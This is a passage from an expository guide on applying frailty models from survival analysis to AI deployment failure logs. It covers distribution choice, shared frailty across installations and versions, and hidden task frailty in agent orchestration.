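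A stricter check is to predict the log's second year from its first. The table compares a gamma distribution with the two-group distribution from the 2%/10% example, which has the same frailty variance of 0.44. Both cases assume that a deployment with frailty 1 averages three failures a year.

| Failures in first year | Expected in second year, gamma | Expected in second year, two groups |
|---|---|---|
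| 0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Under gamma frailty, each additional failure in the first year adds the same amount to the prediction for the second year. With two groups of deployments that differ in frailty, the prediction changes slowly at first, rises sharply between two and four failures, and then levels off. If the second year's failures don't depend on the first year's, frailty either hardly varies between deployments or doesn't last.

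The evaluator should also refit the model with other frailty distributions and compare the fits. The lognormal is a common alternative, and Balan and Putter also offer the positive stable distribution and the power variance family, a broad group that includes the gamma as a limiting case. The choice of distribution also affects conclusions about fixes. Positive stable frailty has an infinite mean, and under it the hazard ratio is closer to 1 from the start but doesn't move any closer over time.

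### When each deployment fails at most once

When each deployment ends at its first failure, these checks are impossible, and the estimate of σ² depends on assumptions about the baseline hazard. *Interpreting Hazard Ratios* (2017) notes that the frailty distribution is hard to specify from data on unrelated individuals. In that case, the evaluator should try several values of σ² and report how the conclusions change.

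Under gamma frailty, the expected frailty of a surviving deployment is S^σ², where S is the share of its group still running. A fix multiplies a deployment's individual hazard by the observed hazard ratio times (S₀/S₁)^σ², where S₀ and S₁ are the shares still running without and with the fix. The table uses the example above, in which the observed ratio is 0.75, S₀ is 33% and S₁ is 50%.

| Assumed frailty variance | Expected frailty of a survivor without the fix | Individual hazard with the fix, relative to without |
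|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The same record fits both a survivor of average frailty and one with a ninth of the average frailty. The fix helps in every row, but the size of its effect on one deployment is uncertain. If the evaluator assumes that this effect never changes, the way the ratio shrinks over time can help narrow down σ², as in the earlier comparison of assistants with and without web access.

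### Deployments that share a model, a customer or a version

Related deployments can supply some of the missing information. *Interpreting Hazard Ratios* uses published studies of identical twins, assuming that twins share their frailty. Two installations at the same customer are a rough equivalent. Suppose half of all installations survive their first year. Both installations at a customer then survive in 25% of cases if they don't share frailty, and in 33% if they share a gamma frailty with a variance of 1. The rate at which both survive reflects only the frailty they share, so the total variance could be larger.

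When deployments share a frailty, the evaluator adds up their failures and cumulative hazards before applying the updating formula. *Modeling unobserved heterogeneity in multistate event history data* uses the same kind of sum to calculate the probability that all members of a cluster survive. Suppose a customer has four installations with a combined cumulative hazard of 3, and σ² is 0.5. If none has failed, each has an expected frailty of 0.4. If one has failed permanently, the other three each have an expected frailty of 0.6, even though they have not failed themselves.

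Analyzing a log may require frailties at more than one level. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes* recommends nested frailties when patients come from several hospitals in several studies. For AI systems, a customer's frailty could multiply the separate frailties of its installations. AI models don't fit neatly into this hierarchy, because many customers use the same model and one customer may use several.

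A log with three AI models provides very little evidence about how much models vary in general, so the evaluator should instead estimate a separate baseline hazard for each model. Separate baselines also allow the models' risks to peak at different ages, which a single frailty multiplier can't represent.

Versions need different treatment because a deployment passes through several of them. A version column lets the baseline hazard jump at each update. The evaluator can then check whether the deployments that failed most often before an update still do afterwards. If they don't, the evaluator shouldn't apply the old version's frailty estimates to the new one.

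### Tasks with a hidden frailty

Several agents can also share the frailty of a task. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Antony Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a controller decides which agent should handle each task. Every task has a hidden frailty with a mean of 1. This frailty multiplies the hazard of completing the task rather than failing it, so agents finish high-frailty tasks quickly.

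Slow progress by one agent then suggests that other agents would be slow too. The paper doesn't require a gamma distribution, but the updating formula applies directly if frailty has one. Suppose σ² is 0.5 and an agent has reached a cumulative completion hazard of 3 (at frailty 1) without finishing. The task's expected frailty is 0.4, so a second agent would probably complete it at 40% of its usual rate. If the task is urgent, the controller might do better to call in a person than to try another agent.

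Antony Oliver and colleagues don't test this idea. They present frailty as motivation for their method but don't use it in their proof that the controller learns to choose well. They also don't measure completion times in their experiment on a change of use. In that experiment, the controller assigns breast cancer cases to an AI classifier or a simulated human expert, and the researchers alter the patient data halfway through so that the human becomes the better choice. The full method classified 99.3% of cases correctly, compared with 90.5% for a version that learned only from past results. But the gap was almost as large when the data didn't change (98.0% against 90.7%), so little of the advantage can come from handling the change better.
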